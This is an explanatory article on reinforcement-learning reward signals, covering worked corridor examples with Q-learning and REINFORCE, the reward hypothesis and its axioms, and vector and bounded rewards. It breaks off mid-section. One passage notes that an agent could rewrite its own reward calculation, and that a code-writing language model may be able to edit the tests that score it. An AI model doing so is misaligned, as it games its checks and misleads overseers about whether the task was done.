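# Reward signals in reinforcement learning: what they are, whether they are bounded, and what their scale means

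## What is a reward signal, and what does a learning algorithm do with it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result with a number called the reward signal, and a learning algorithm uses that number to make some actions more likely and others less. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and walking robots this way, and more recently the large language models behind chatbots. In the mathematics, a reward is a quantity in an equation. It doesn't have to involve treats or pleasure, though the word comes from the psychology of animal learning and still suggests them.

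### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, with an exit in square 5. On each step it moves one square left or right, except that a move left from square 1 leaves it where it is. The robot's decision-maker is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin", and is given as a probability for each action. The designer writes a reward function, the rule or program that assigns a reward to each situation, action or outcome. Here, the move that reaches the exit earns 1 and every other move earns 0. The reward signal is the sequence of numbers that the reward function produces as the robot moves, one per step.

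Most algorithms aim at something larger than the next reward. They aim at the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward, usually discounted. The discount factor, written gamma, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. Set gamma to 0.9 and send the robot straight to the exit. It makes four moves and collects 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the return from the start is

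0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.9² × 0) + (0.9³ × 1) = 0.729

A robot that steps back from square 2 to square 1 before setting off again needs six moves, so its return drops to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The direct walk ends with the same reward and is better only because of the discount. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor as an assumption about how long the interaction will last, with a gamma of 0.9 meaning a one-in-ten chance of ending at each step. Discounting also keeps the return finite in continuing tasks, which run without end, such as regulating a refinery. In such a task, a reward of 1 on every step would add up to infinity without a discount, but adds up to 10 with a gamma of 0.9. The corridor is an episodic task, one that ends and restarts, so it wouldn't need a discount if the robot's speed didn't matter.

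Value is the return expected from a situation or action under a given policy. It is a forecast, and it changes when the policy does:

| Square | Reward for stepping right | Value if the robot always goes right | Value if it tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.712 |
| 5 (exit) | none | 0 | 0 |

Stepping from square 2 into square 3 earns no reward, but square 3 has a value of 0.9 for a robot that always goes right. Entering the exit earns the only reward in the corridor, but the exit's value is 0 because nothing comes after it. Confusing reward with value seems to be a common mistake. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts it first in a list of practical pitfalls.

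The advantage of an action is how much better it did than a baseline, such as the average. When the coin-tossing robot is in square 3, neither move earns a reward itself, but moving right takes it to square 4 and is worth 0.9 × 0.712, or 0.641. Moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.336, or 0.302. The average is 0.472, so moving right has an advantage of about 0.17 and moving left has an advantage of about −0.17.

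### Why a reward is not a loss

Reward differs from the loss used in supervised learning by more than its sign. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from it. Because a known formula computes the loss from the output, calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) to reduce the loss.

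A reward carries much less information. Suppose the robot goes left in square 3 and receives 0. That 0 doesn't show what moving right would have earned. There is also no formula connecting the network's output to the reward, because the output affects the reward only by moving the robot's wheels across the floor. So the algorithm has to try different actions and compare their rewards. The data it learns from also depend on how the robot behaves. If the robot never leaves the left half of the corridor, the algorithm never gets a reward of 1 to learn from.

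Arbital's *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include supervised learning, because one can define rewards from the data and the loss. Turning a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one is harder, because a reward alone does not supply the right answers. The word "loss" adds to the confusion, since most reinforcement learning code minimises a quantity with that name, which programmers build from rewards so that standard optimisation software can carry out the update.

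### Q-learning: the reward corrects a forecast

What, then, does an algorithm do with the number? One large family of methods uses it to correct predictions. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate of the value of every action in every situation. For the corridor that is a small table, with an entry for "left" and one for "right" in each square. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, write the update as a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh target. Rearranged, it reads:

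new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × temporal-difference error

temporal-difference error = reward + gamma × (best estimate in the next square) − old estimate

The temporal-difference error is the gap between the table's prediction and a new estimate made after one more step of experience. The learning rate sets how much of that gap each update closes.

Every entry starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. As the robot wanders, every error is 0 and the table does not change, until it happens to step from square 4 into the exit. The reward for that step is 1, no further reward can follow the exit, and the old estimate was 0, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The entry for "right in square 4" rises by half of that, from 0 to 0.5.

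The new estimate can also change the robot's behaviour. A Q-learning agent typically picks the action with the highest estimate, with occasional random moves to explore. In square 4, "right" now has an estimate of 0.5 and "left" has 0, so the robot goes right. If it walks directly to the exit on its second attempt, the step from square 3 to square 4 earns a reward of 0, but because square 4 now has an estimate of 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The estimate for "right" in square 3 rises to 0.225, even though that step earned no reward. The next step raises the estimate for "right" in square 4 from 0.5 to 0.75. If the robot walks directly to the exit again on its third and fourth attempts, the entry for square 2 rises above zero on the third and the entry for square 1 on the fourth, as the effect of the exit reward spreads back one square per attempt.

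In Q-learning, the effect of a reward depends on the current estimate. If the robot keeps trying every move in every square, the entries for "right" settle at 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the values of the always-right policy. The exit still gives a reward of 1 each time, but the error there is now 1 − 1 = 0, so the estimate no longer changes. If the wheels then slip in square 4, the robot stays put and receives 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and the estimate falls to 0.95.

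### REINFORCE: the reward multiplies a nudge

The other large family skips the forecasts and adjusts the policy directly. Its simplest member, REINFORCE, comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each attempt the rule changes every weight in the network by

learning rate × (reward − baseline) × (slope of the log-probability of the action taken)

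The last factor is the direction in which a small change to the weight would make the chosen action more probable. Using the logarithm of the probability corrects the average for the fact that the policy tries some actions more often than others. This factor is multiplied by the reward minus the baseline. If that difference is positive, the update makes the action more likely next time; if it is negative, the action becomes less likely; and if it is zero, the weight doesn't change.

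For a network with a single on-off output, Williams shows that the slope is (y − p) times the input, where p is the probability of "right" and y is 1 if the robot went right and 0 if it went left. Suppose the robot starts in square 4 and each attempt ends after one move. It has one weight, which starts at 0, and an input of 1, so the probability of going right is 0.5. The robot goes right and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no baseline, the weight changes by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.25, which raises the probability of going right to 0.562. If the robot had gone left, the reward of 0 would have made the change 0.

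Subtracting a baseline of 0.5, the average reward of a coin-tossing robot on this one-move task, changes that. Moving right then gives a change of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125, and moving left gives 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) × (0 − 0.5), which is also 0.125. Either way the probability of "right" rises to 0.531, so the robot learns as much from failure as from success. Without the baseline, the change was 0.25 half the time and 0 the other half, so the average is the same but the change no longer varies. Williams proves that the average update follows the slope of the expected reward for any baseline that does not depend on the action just taken. The proof gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another, and Williams could report only a general belief that comparing each reward with a running average of earlier ones works better.

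When an attempt has several actions and a single reward at the end, the rule adds up the nudges for all the actions and multiplies the total by that reward. In the dithering walk of six moves, suppose each square has its own weight, every probability is 0.5, there is no baseline, and the reward is an undiscounted 1. The robot went right twice in square 1, so that weight rises by 0.5. It went right once in each of squares 3 and 4, so those weights rise by 0.25. In square 2 it went left once and right once, so the two nudges cancel. REINFORCE cannot single out the wasted step within one walk. It strengthens every action in a successful attempt, including the foolish ones, and relies on many attempts to make the foolish ones less likely.

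Language-model training uses algorithms derived from this rule. The actions are the words or word fragments the model produces, and the reward often comes only after the answer is complete. A reward of 2 instead of 1 would double each of the changes above, which is one reason the scale of rewards matters in practice.

### Does the network receive its reward?

In both examples, the reward was an input to the update but never to the policy. The corridor robot's network has one input, its position, and one output, a choice of direction. The 1 for reaching the exit exists in the training program, which uses it to change a weight and can then discard it. In Williams's set-up, every unit in the network receives the reward as a signal for changing weights, separately from the pattern of inputs that the unit turns into an output. In Murphy's notation, the policy is a function of the agent's internal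 state, while the learning algorithm is a function of the old weights, the state, the action and the reward.

Deleting the reward function after training therefore changes nothing about the robot's behavior, and it will walk to the exit exactly as before. The same is true of a language model trained on a checker's verdicts. The verdicts changed its weights, but they were not part of the text it processed.

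Textbook definitions can seem to contradict this, mostly because they use "agent" differently. *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent that at every step observes the state of the world and the reward it has received. "Agent" there means the whole learner, including both the policy and the learning algorithm, which does receive the reward. In discussions of language models, "the agent" or "the model" usually means the trained network alone, so a statement that is true of the whole learner can easily be false of the network.

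There are exceptions, though. Decision transformers, a design from 2021, take a return as one of their inputs. They train on recordings of past attempts in which each step is labelled with the return from that point on, and the network learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the label. This is supervised learning, so no reward multiplies the update. To get good behaviour from the trained network, the user enters a high return. If a designer labelled recordings of the corridor with discounted returns, an input of 0.729 at square 1 would produce the direct walk, and an input of 0.59 would produce the dithering one. The input specifies the return the user wants, and the network need not have received that return itself.

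Other agents take past rewards as input. Sometimes they have to, because the task is to learn which actions are rewarded. Murphy's example is a set of slot machines with unknown odds, where the sensible choice depends on the wins and losses so far. An agent that starts with no opinion about a machine and then wins three times in four pulls should estimate the chance of a win at about two in three. To act on that estimate, its policy needs the past rewards or a summary of them. Engineers build recurrent networks that receive the previous reward with each new observation. A language model can do something similar when its prompt includes earlier attempts and their scores, and its behaviour may then improve without any change to its weights. A reward can also enter the input by accident, as when a video game shows the score on the screen that the network takes as input.

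### Who computes the number

Neither update rule depends on where the reward comes from. In a game, the reward can be the change in score from one moment to the next. For mathematics and programming tasks, engineers write a checker that compares an answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. The checker's output is called a verifiable reward and is often 0 for wrong and 1 for right.

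People can also supply the reward, knowingly or not. Murphy describes a system that chooses which advert to show on a web page to get as many clicks as possible; visitors to the page produce the rewards without knowing it. Having people grade millions of chatbot answers would be slow, so developers collect a smaller set of judgements and use it to train a reward model, a network that outputs a reward for answers no person has seen. In another of Murphy's examples, a network compares a camera image with a written goal and scores how well they match. Given the goal "The robot is at the exit", such a network could provide the reward in the corridor example without a sensor at the door.

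An agent can also compute its own reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace this practice to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced methods for artificial curiosity. A common method rewards the agent for reaching situations that its model predicts poorly, so the reward is high in unfamiliar places and disappears as they become familiar. A robot trained this way would explore the corridor even if nobody had put a reward at the exit.

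### Inside or outside the agent

In the standard diagram, which most textbooks adopt, the agent sends actions to the environment, and the environment sends back a new situation and a reward. Curiosity fits this convention awkwardly. The convention places the reward in the environment because anything the agent cannot change at will counts as environment, including a robot's own wheels and sensors. The agent must not be able to rewrite the reward calculation freely, or it could give itself a reward of 1 on every step and stay in square 1, and there would be no task left. An agent may still know its reward function exactly and find the task hard, just as someone may know what a solved Rubik's cube looks like and be unable to solve one.

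This diagram works well for engineers, but Singh and colleagues call it "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to connect it with animals. When a rat finds food, the rat's own nervous system produces the reward signal, through its dopamine system for example, from sensory input and the state of the body. Singh and colleagues therefore redraw the diagram with two environments. The external environment sends sensations to the organism. The internal environment, which is part of the organism, contains a "critic" that turns sensations into rewards, so all rewards are internal on this view. The learning agent is only a part of the organism, and it receives states and rewards from the internal environment and returns decisions.

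In their experiments, the reward function that produced the fittest creatures differed from fitness itself, the measure the experimenters cared about. Each simulated creature lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The team tried 3,240 reward functions on creatures that learned by Q-learning. Many produced fitter creatures than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the creature was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 when it was thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 when it was neither. The team's view is that evolution has done the search for a good reward function in animals.

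*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller version of the work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, notes that psychologists use "reward" for objects and events, such as food, and "reward signal" for what neurons produce in response. What reinforcement learning calls a reward is the psychologists' reward signal. The paper also acknowledges that its redrawn picture leaves the framework materially unchanged, and both update rules above do run identically wherever one draws the boundary between agent and environment. Murphy's opening diagram has the agent compute rewards internally, by comparing its state with its goal, while his formal definition a few pages later has the environment send them.

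The freedom to move this line suggests how loosely the field defines an agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain of an "environment spotlight", a habit of modelling environments carefully and agents hardly at all. Another of their dogmas is the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Sensorimotor AI's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* (2026) describes a talk in which Abel compared "agency" today with "computation" before Alan Turing, as a word everyone uses without a precise definition.

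None of this matters for the corridor robot, because it cannot reach the program that scores it. But a language model that writes software may be able to edit the tests that determine its reward. The textbook convention still counts those tests as part of the environment, even though the reason for doing so, that the agent cannot change them at will, no longer holds.

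## Does reward have to be a single number?

The update rules for Q-learning and REINFORCE both use one number per step as the reward, wherever one draws the line between agent and environment. Most goals aren't single numbers. The designer of a driverless taxi wants it to be safe, punctual and cheap to run, and has to combine those goals into one number before using either method. Mathematicians now know exactly when this works, though researchers still disagree about what the result means.

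### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the optimistic view its standard wording in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be understood well as an attempt to maximise the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives over time. A scalar is a single number, as opposed to a vector, which is a list of numbers.

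People often confuse this 2004 hypothesis with a later claim. In 2021 Sutton joined David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup in arguing that "reward is enough", meaning that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward". *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes one of their examples, in which an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. The later claim is a prediction about which abilities an agent would develop by pursuing a reward. The 2004 hypothesis is only about whether a reward can express a goal, so it could be true even if the agent never developed those abilities.

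The two claims are connected if one accepts the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that, under this definition, the reward hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

To test the hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences must cover distributions of histories, meaning possible histories with their probabilities. For the corridor robot, a designer might compare reaching the exit in six moves for certain with a 50% chance of reaching it in four moves and a 50% chance of never reaching it. The preferences don't depend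 on the environment, which only limits which histories can happen. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onward, the designer never prefers the other's distribution of histories. A reward function expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the designer does.

Requiring a reward function to rank all policies is a demanding test. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if the goal were just one deterministic policy, a reward function could always express it by giving 1 for every action that agrees with the policy and 0 for the rest. They use the full ranking because in hard tasks the algorithm rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly.

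### Five conditions on a goal

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational preferences under uncertainty. The modern version has four, which Bowling and colleagues illustrate with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

- Completeness requires a verdict on every pair of options. Offered an apple or a banana, a person must prefer one or be equally happy with either.
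- Transitivity rules out preferences that go round in a circle. Someone who prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate must prefer the apple to the chocolate.
- Independence requires a shared alternative to make no difference. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
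- Continuity requires a break-even point. Someone who ranks apple above banana above chocolate must find some weighted coin, with an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, exactly as good as a banana for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a number, called a utility, assigned to each outcome. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest experience, and Bowling and colleagues needed a fifth axiom to derive those.

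Under the axiom of temporal gamma-indifference, putting the same step in front of two possible futures shrinks the strength of preference between them by a factor gamma. This factor is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step but not on the futures. For example, if one future is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and gamma is 0.9, then after a step with no reward is added in front of both, they are worth 0.9 and 0.

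The axiom can express this without mentioning utilities, by comparing two gambles. The first gives the good future after a delay with probability 1/1.9 (about 0.53), and otherwise the bad future immediately. The second gives the bad future after a delay with probability 0.53, and otherwise the good future immediately. Both have an expected value of 0.47, so the agent must be indifferent between them. If gamma is 1, each outcome has probability 1/2, and the axiom means that the agent doesn't mind which of the two futures is delayed, even if it much prefers one of them.

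Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward function and a discount such that

utility of a history = reward for its first step + gamma × utility of the rest

where an empty history has a utility of 0 and the designer prefers whichever distribution has the higher expected utility. Apart from a discount that can vary from step to step, this is the return from the corridor example. A gamma of 1 everywhere gives a plain sum, and a gamma of 0 at certain steps cuts a long run into episodes. The designer doesn't get to choose among these, because the preferences determine gamma. They also determine the reward up to a positive factor, so doubling every reward expresses the same goal and only the ratios carry meaning. Bowling and colleagues even give an efficient algorithm for working out the reward from the preferences.

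So a goal fits into one Markov reward exactly when it meets the five conditions. Several quite ordinary goals don't.

### A limit on the average

Many engineering goals have the form "get as much of this as possible without using too much of that". Researchers call these constrained problems, and Bowling and colleagues use a tiny one to show how they break the axioms. An agent makes two moves, each L or R, which gives four possible histories. It has to maximise the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of a second from going negative. To make this concrete, let the first be a taxi's takings and the second the change in its battery charge, with these totals:

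| History | Takings | Change in charge |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 2 | −1 |
| LR | 0.5 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the operator can choose either a fair coin toss between RL and RR or LL for certain. The toss has average takings of 0.5 and an average change in charge of 0, which is within the limit. LL has takings of 2 but breaks the limit because it loses charge, so the operator must prefer the toss.

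If we now add a second fair coin, the operator gets their chosen option on heads and RR on tails. If they picked the toss, the average takings are 0.25 and the average change in charge is 0.5. If they picked LL, the averages are 1 and 0. Both choices are now within the limit, because the charge gained on tails offsets the excess charge LL uses on heads. LL brings in more money, so the operator's preference reverses. This violates independence, since the tails outcome is the same in both cases.

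Continuity fails as well. A coin toss between LR and RR has average takings of 0.25 and leaves the charge unchanged, so it ranks above LL and below the toss between RL and RR. Continuity requires some mixture of LL and the RL/RR toss to be exactly as good as the LR/RR toss, but none is. Any chance of LL, however small, pushes the average charge below zero and makes the mixture unacceptable. With no chance of LL, the mixture is just the RL/RR toss, which is better.

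The best policy in this example is to toss a fair coin between LL and RR, which on average takes 1 and leaves the charge unchanged. No single reward can make this the only best policy. The expected return of the toss is the average of the returns of LL and RR, so if the toss is optimal, LL is optimal too, even though it runs the battery down. With a single reward, some deterministic policy is best from every starting point. In constrained problems, the best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the agent starts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces both of these known differences to the fact that constrained problems violate independence as well as continuity.

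The taxi operator does not seem irrational, though. A company whose taxis share one depot has this kind of budget, and sending half of them out to earn while the other half recharge is good management.

### Aversion to risk

An agent that maximizes expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a sure 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. Many people would take the 5. One way to make the agent more cautious is to subtract a penalty for variance, the usual measure of how much the total reward fluctuates.

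In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses between an action that gives 0 and one that gives 1. Suppose the score is the average total reward minus three times the variance of the total. If the agent always chooses the 1, its total is 1 or 2 with equal chance, so its score is 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1 and its score is 1. The agent therefore has to remember the first reward to get the best score. Maximising a Markov reward never requires that kind of memory, so no such reward produces this policy.

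Bowling and colleagues blame the fifth axiom. They suggest including the first payment in the current situation, so that a designer can reward the opposite choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, blames independence instead. A variance penalty violates both axioms. With the same penalty, a certain total of 1 scores 1, and a coin toss between 1 and 2 scores 0.75. If each has a half chance of being replaced by a certain 2, the scores become 0.75 and about 1.19, which reverses the order and so violates independence. Including the first payment therefore recovers the best policy in this example but not the whole ranking. The ranking is hard to defend anyway, since it puts a certain 1 above a gamble that never yields less than 1.

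The best-known case against independence, which Abel and colleagues cite, comes from the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. Many people would choose a guaranteed million over an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both sides, so under independence anyone who prefers the guaranteed million should also prefer the 11% chance of a million. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that how people behave is separate from how they would express their goals.

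Another kind of caution satisfies the first four axioms but fails the fifth. An agent might maximise the expected square root of its total income, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. This is an expected utility, so it meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. On its own, an income of 36 has a utility of 6 and an income of 225 has a utility of 15. After an earlier payment of 64, which has a utility of 8, the same incomes bring the total to 100 and 289 and add only 2 and 9. The first addition is a third of its original size and the second is three fifths, so no single gamma fits the step that paid 64.

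Skalse and Abate prove that, for a fixed discount of at least 0.5, if two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. A designer therefore can't make the agent more cautious about risk by changing the rewards for each step while keeping that order. There are exceptions when only some histories are possible, for instance when the agent can never reach the same situation by two routes, but a designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to use them.

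### When the right action depends on an earlier one

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic search for goals that no Markov reward can express. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of fixed-length histories. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward can capture, and two environments with two states each are enough to show why.

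In one environment, the designer accepts only the policy that takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. But an agent that takes action 2 in the left state never reaches the right state. No reward can separate this policy from one that would take action 2 in both states, because the two behave identically. Bowling and colleagues reject this goal before they get to their axioms, because it violates their assumption that a designer judges policies by the histories they produce.

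In the other, more troubling environment, the designer wants the agent to take a different action in each of the two states, but doesn't mind which action goes with which state. For example, a pill might have to be taken once a day, in either the morning or the evening. Under a Markov reward, the best action in one state doesn't depend on what the agent did in the other. So if "morning only" and "evening only" are both optimal, taking the pill and skipping it must be equally good at each time of day, which makes taking it twice or not at all optimal too.

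This goal breaks the fifth axiom. A patient who took the pill in the morning should prefer an evening without one, and a patient who skipped it should prefer an evening with one. Gamma can shrink the difference in value between two futures, but it can't reverse which one is better. Adding memory again fixes the problem. If the state includes whether the patient has already taken today's pill, an ordinary reward is enough.

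A slightly different goal can be achievable even without more memory. If the rule is "at most one pill a day", a reward of −1 per pill gives 0 for none, −1 for one and −2 for two, so the acceptable policies all score higher than the bad one. But it can't make the acceptable policies equally good.

These failures also occur when sets of policies are chosen at random, not only in hand-made puzzles. Abel, Dabney and colleagues wrote an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single action, and solves a set of linear inequalities. They ran it on 200 random sets of policies at a time, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In almost every condition, some of the sets had no suitable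 reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment can't show how often a designer would run into the problem.

### Is the hypothesis false?

In their 2022 workshop paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate base that conclusion on risk-averse goals and two other families of goals.

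The first consists of goals that involve several rewards at once. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes strict priorities, limits like the taxi's, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximizing the lowest of several totals. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group of people.

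The second family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, depends on what could happen as well as on what does. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. The agent may never return, so its history may not show whether it obeyed. For one known environment, a designer can list the places from which return is impossible and penalise them. But no single reward function does this for every environment, and making the list requires the kind of knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed not to need.

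Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that each of these goals violates one of the conditions. A strict priority violates continuity. A modal goal seems to fall outside the framework altogether, because it isn't a preference over histories. Raising the lowest total violates independence. Suppose a taxi can serve only one of two passengers, and it makes no difference which. Independence then implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking one. But a designer who cares about the worse-off passenger will prefer the coin toss, because it gives each passenger an equal chance. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case to argue against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967.

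Bowling and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proofs, and Bowling and colleagues say their result neither affirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. The remaining question is whether a goal that breaks an axiom can still be reasonable. It seems hard to deny that the goal in the coin toss example is.

*Three Dogmas* makes the same point against completeness, the axiom that any two outcomes can be compared. Abel and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea that some goods, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. Even a walk on the beach and a breakfast may not be. This is different from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two careers would let a small bonus decide the matter, whereas someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose once the bonus is added. A reward function can't represent this inability to compare,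 because two numbers are always either equal or unequal. Whoever writes one has to judge how every pair of outcomes compares, including pairs on which they have no view.

Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which encourages exploration. An agent with this bonus prefers a coin toss between two equally good actions to either action alone. This appears to violate the independence axiom, which implies that a random choice between two equally good options is no better than either one. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves this conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment and not to the agent's own coin tosses. Under that narrower reading, the bonus is consistent with the axioms.

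The reward hypothesis looks too strong as a claim about all goals and purposes. It holds up much better for designers who are willing to compare every outcome, trade every risk against some gain, and let the agent remember whatever matters. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating reward as a notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word means nothing outside a language. It gets its meaning from the ranking of policies it helps to express. They list other notations that can express more, including logical formulas about time, which could state a goal such as "recharge before each delivery and never enter the stairwell".

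### What changes when the reward is a vector

Vamplew and colleagues want agents to receive a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each thing the designer cares about. Most of the methods used with single-number rewards still work. In a vector version of Q-learning, every entry in the table is a list of estimates, perhaps one for punctuality and one for energy. The agent calculates a temporal-difference error for each part with the same formula as before. To choose an action, it needs a rule for deciding which list is best, since it can't simply pick the largest as it would with single numbers. It has to use the same rule in the update, so that all the parts of the error refer to the same next action.

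The simplest way to combine the parts of a vector reward is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. The vector is then unnecessary, because the designer could compute the sum before the agent sees the reward, as developers often do when they train language models on several scores. This loses nothing if the designer knows the right weights in advance, those weights stay the same however much of each good the agent has, and only the averages matter.

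Weighting loses something when one aim has absolute priority. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that meet the first three axioms but not continuity still have utilities, but these utilities are vectors. One compares them like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues apply this to an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe result. Two numbers are then enough, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else.

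A large penalty can't fully replace a rule that puts safety first. If a disaster carries a penalty of 1,000,000 and a shortcut adds 1 to the reward, the agent will take the shortcut whenever the added risk is below one in a million. In a path-planning example by Shakerinava and colleagues, minimising length plus a penalty gives a route through the danger zone, while putting safety first gives a route around it. When the environment is known and fixed, a designer may still find a single reward that is good enough.

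An agent that follows the dictionary rule will accept any delay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, so a real taxi that followed it would probably never drive at all.

Weighting can also miss a compromise. Suppose a taxi has only three driving styles, which score 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and 4 for each. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme styles gets at least 5 and the middle style gets 4, so no weighting selects the middle style. In geometric terms, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, a weighted sum can't reach the parts of the trade-off curve that bend inward. How much this matters depends on whether good averages are enough. Alternating between the extremes averages 5 for each, which is better than the middle style's 4. But each passenger would get either a fast, rough ride or a slow, smooth one, and someone who wants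 every ride to be tolerable has good reason to choose the middle style.

For goals of this kind, Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the weights change during training. The designer chooses a smooth formula that combines the expected totals, and the algorithm adjusts the policy in whichever direction raises the result. Suppose the formula multiplies two totals, currently 4 and 1. A small gain in the first total raises the product by 1 times that gain, and the same gain in the second raises it by 4 times that gain. The update is therefore a weighted sum that gives the smaller total more weight, and the weights change as the totals do. To fix the weights at the start, the designer would have to guess where training would end up.

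Summing rewards also discards information, even when the sum still identifies the best policy. If a designer adds rewards of 2 and 3, the agent receives 5 and can't tell this from 5 and 0. If the designer later decides that energy matters more, an agent that kept the rewards separate can adapt quickly, while one that learned only from the sum may have to start again. Vamplew and colleagues propose training a set of policies, one for each reasonable trade-off, and letting people choose one, review the results and adjust their choice. They expect such an agent to be easier to question after an accident, because it could report which aim it gave up for which. The approach depends on the designer listing the right aims, and they concede that separate rewards wouldn't guarantee control over a superhuman system.

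Vamplew and colleagues' argument from biology is weaker. They argue that animals have no single objective, because hunger, thirst and pain are separate drives, and the value of food relative to water changes with the state of the body. But this changing value doesn't require a vector reward. Singh and colleagues' simulated creatures learned to balance food and water from one number per step, which varied with their hunger and thirst.

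## Must rewards lie in a fixed range such as zero to one?

Rewards do not have to lie in a fixed range. Singh and colleagues' creatures earned between −0.05 and 1 per step, but by definition a reward only has to be a real number, so −5,000 or 3.7 million would also qualify. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) describe the reward at each step as a simple number, and Bowling and colleagues put no limits on the reward function in their theorem.

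Many theorists nevertheless assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 inclusive. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) includes this range in its definition of a reward function, so a reader could easily mistake it for part of what a reward is. Theorists add ranges for several reasons, and which quantity needs a limit depends on the reason.

### Converting any range to 0 to 1

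If the lowest and highest possible rewards are known, converting them to [0,1] takes one subtraction and one division:

new reward = (old reward − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

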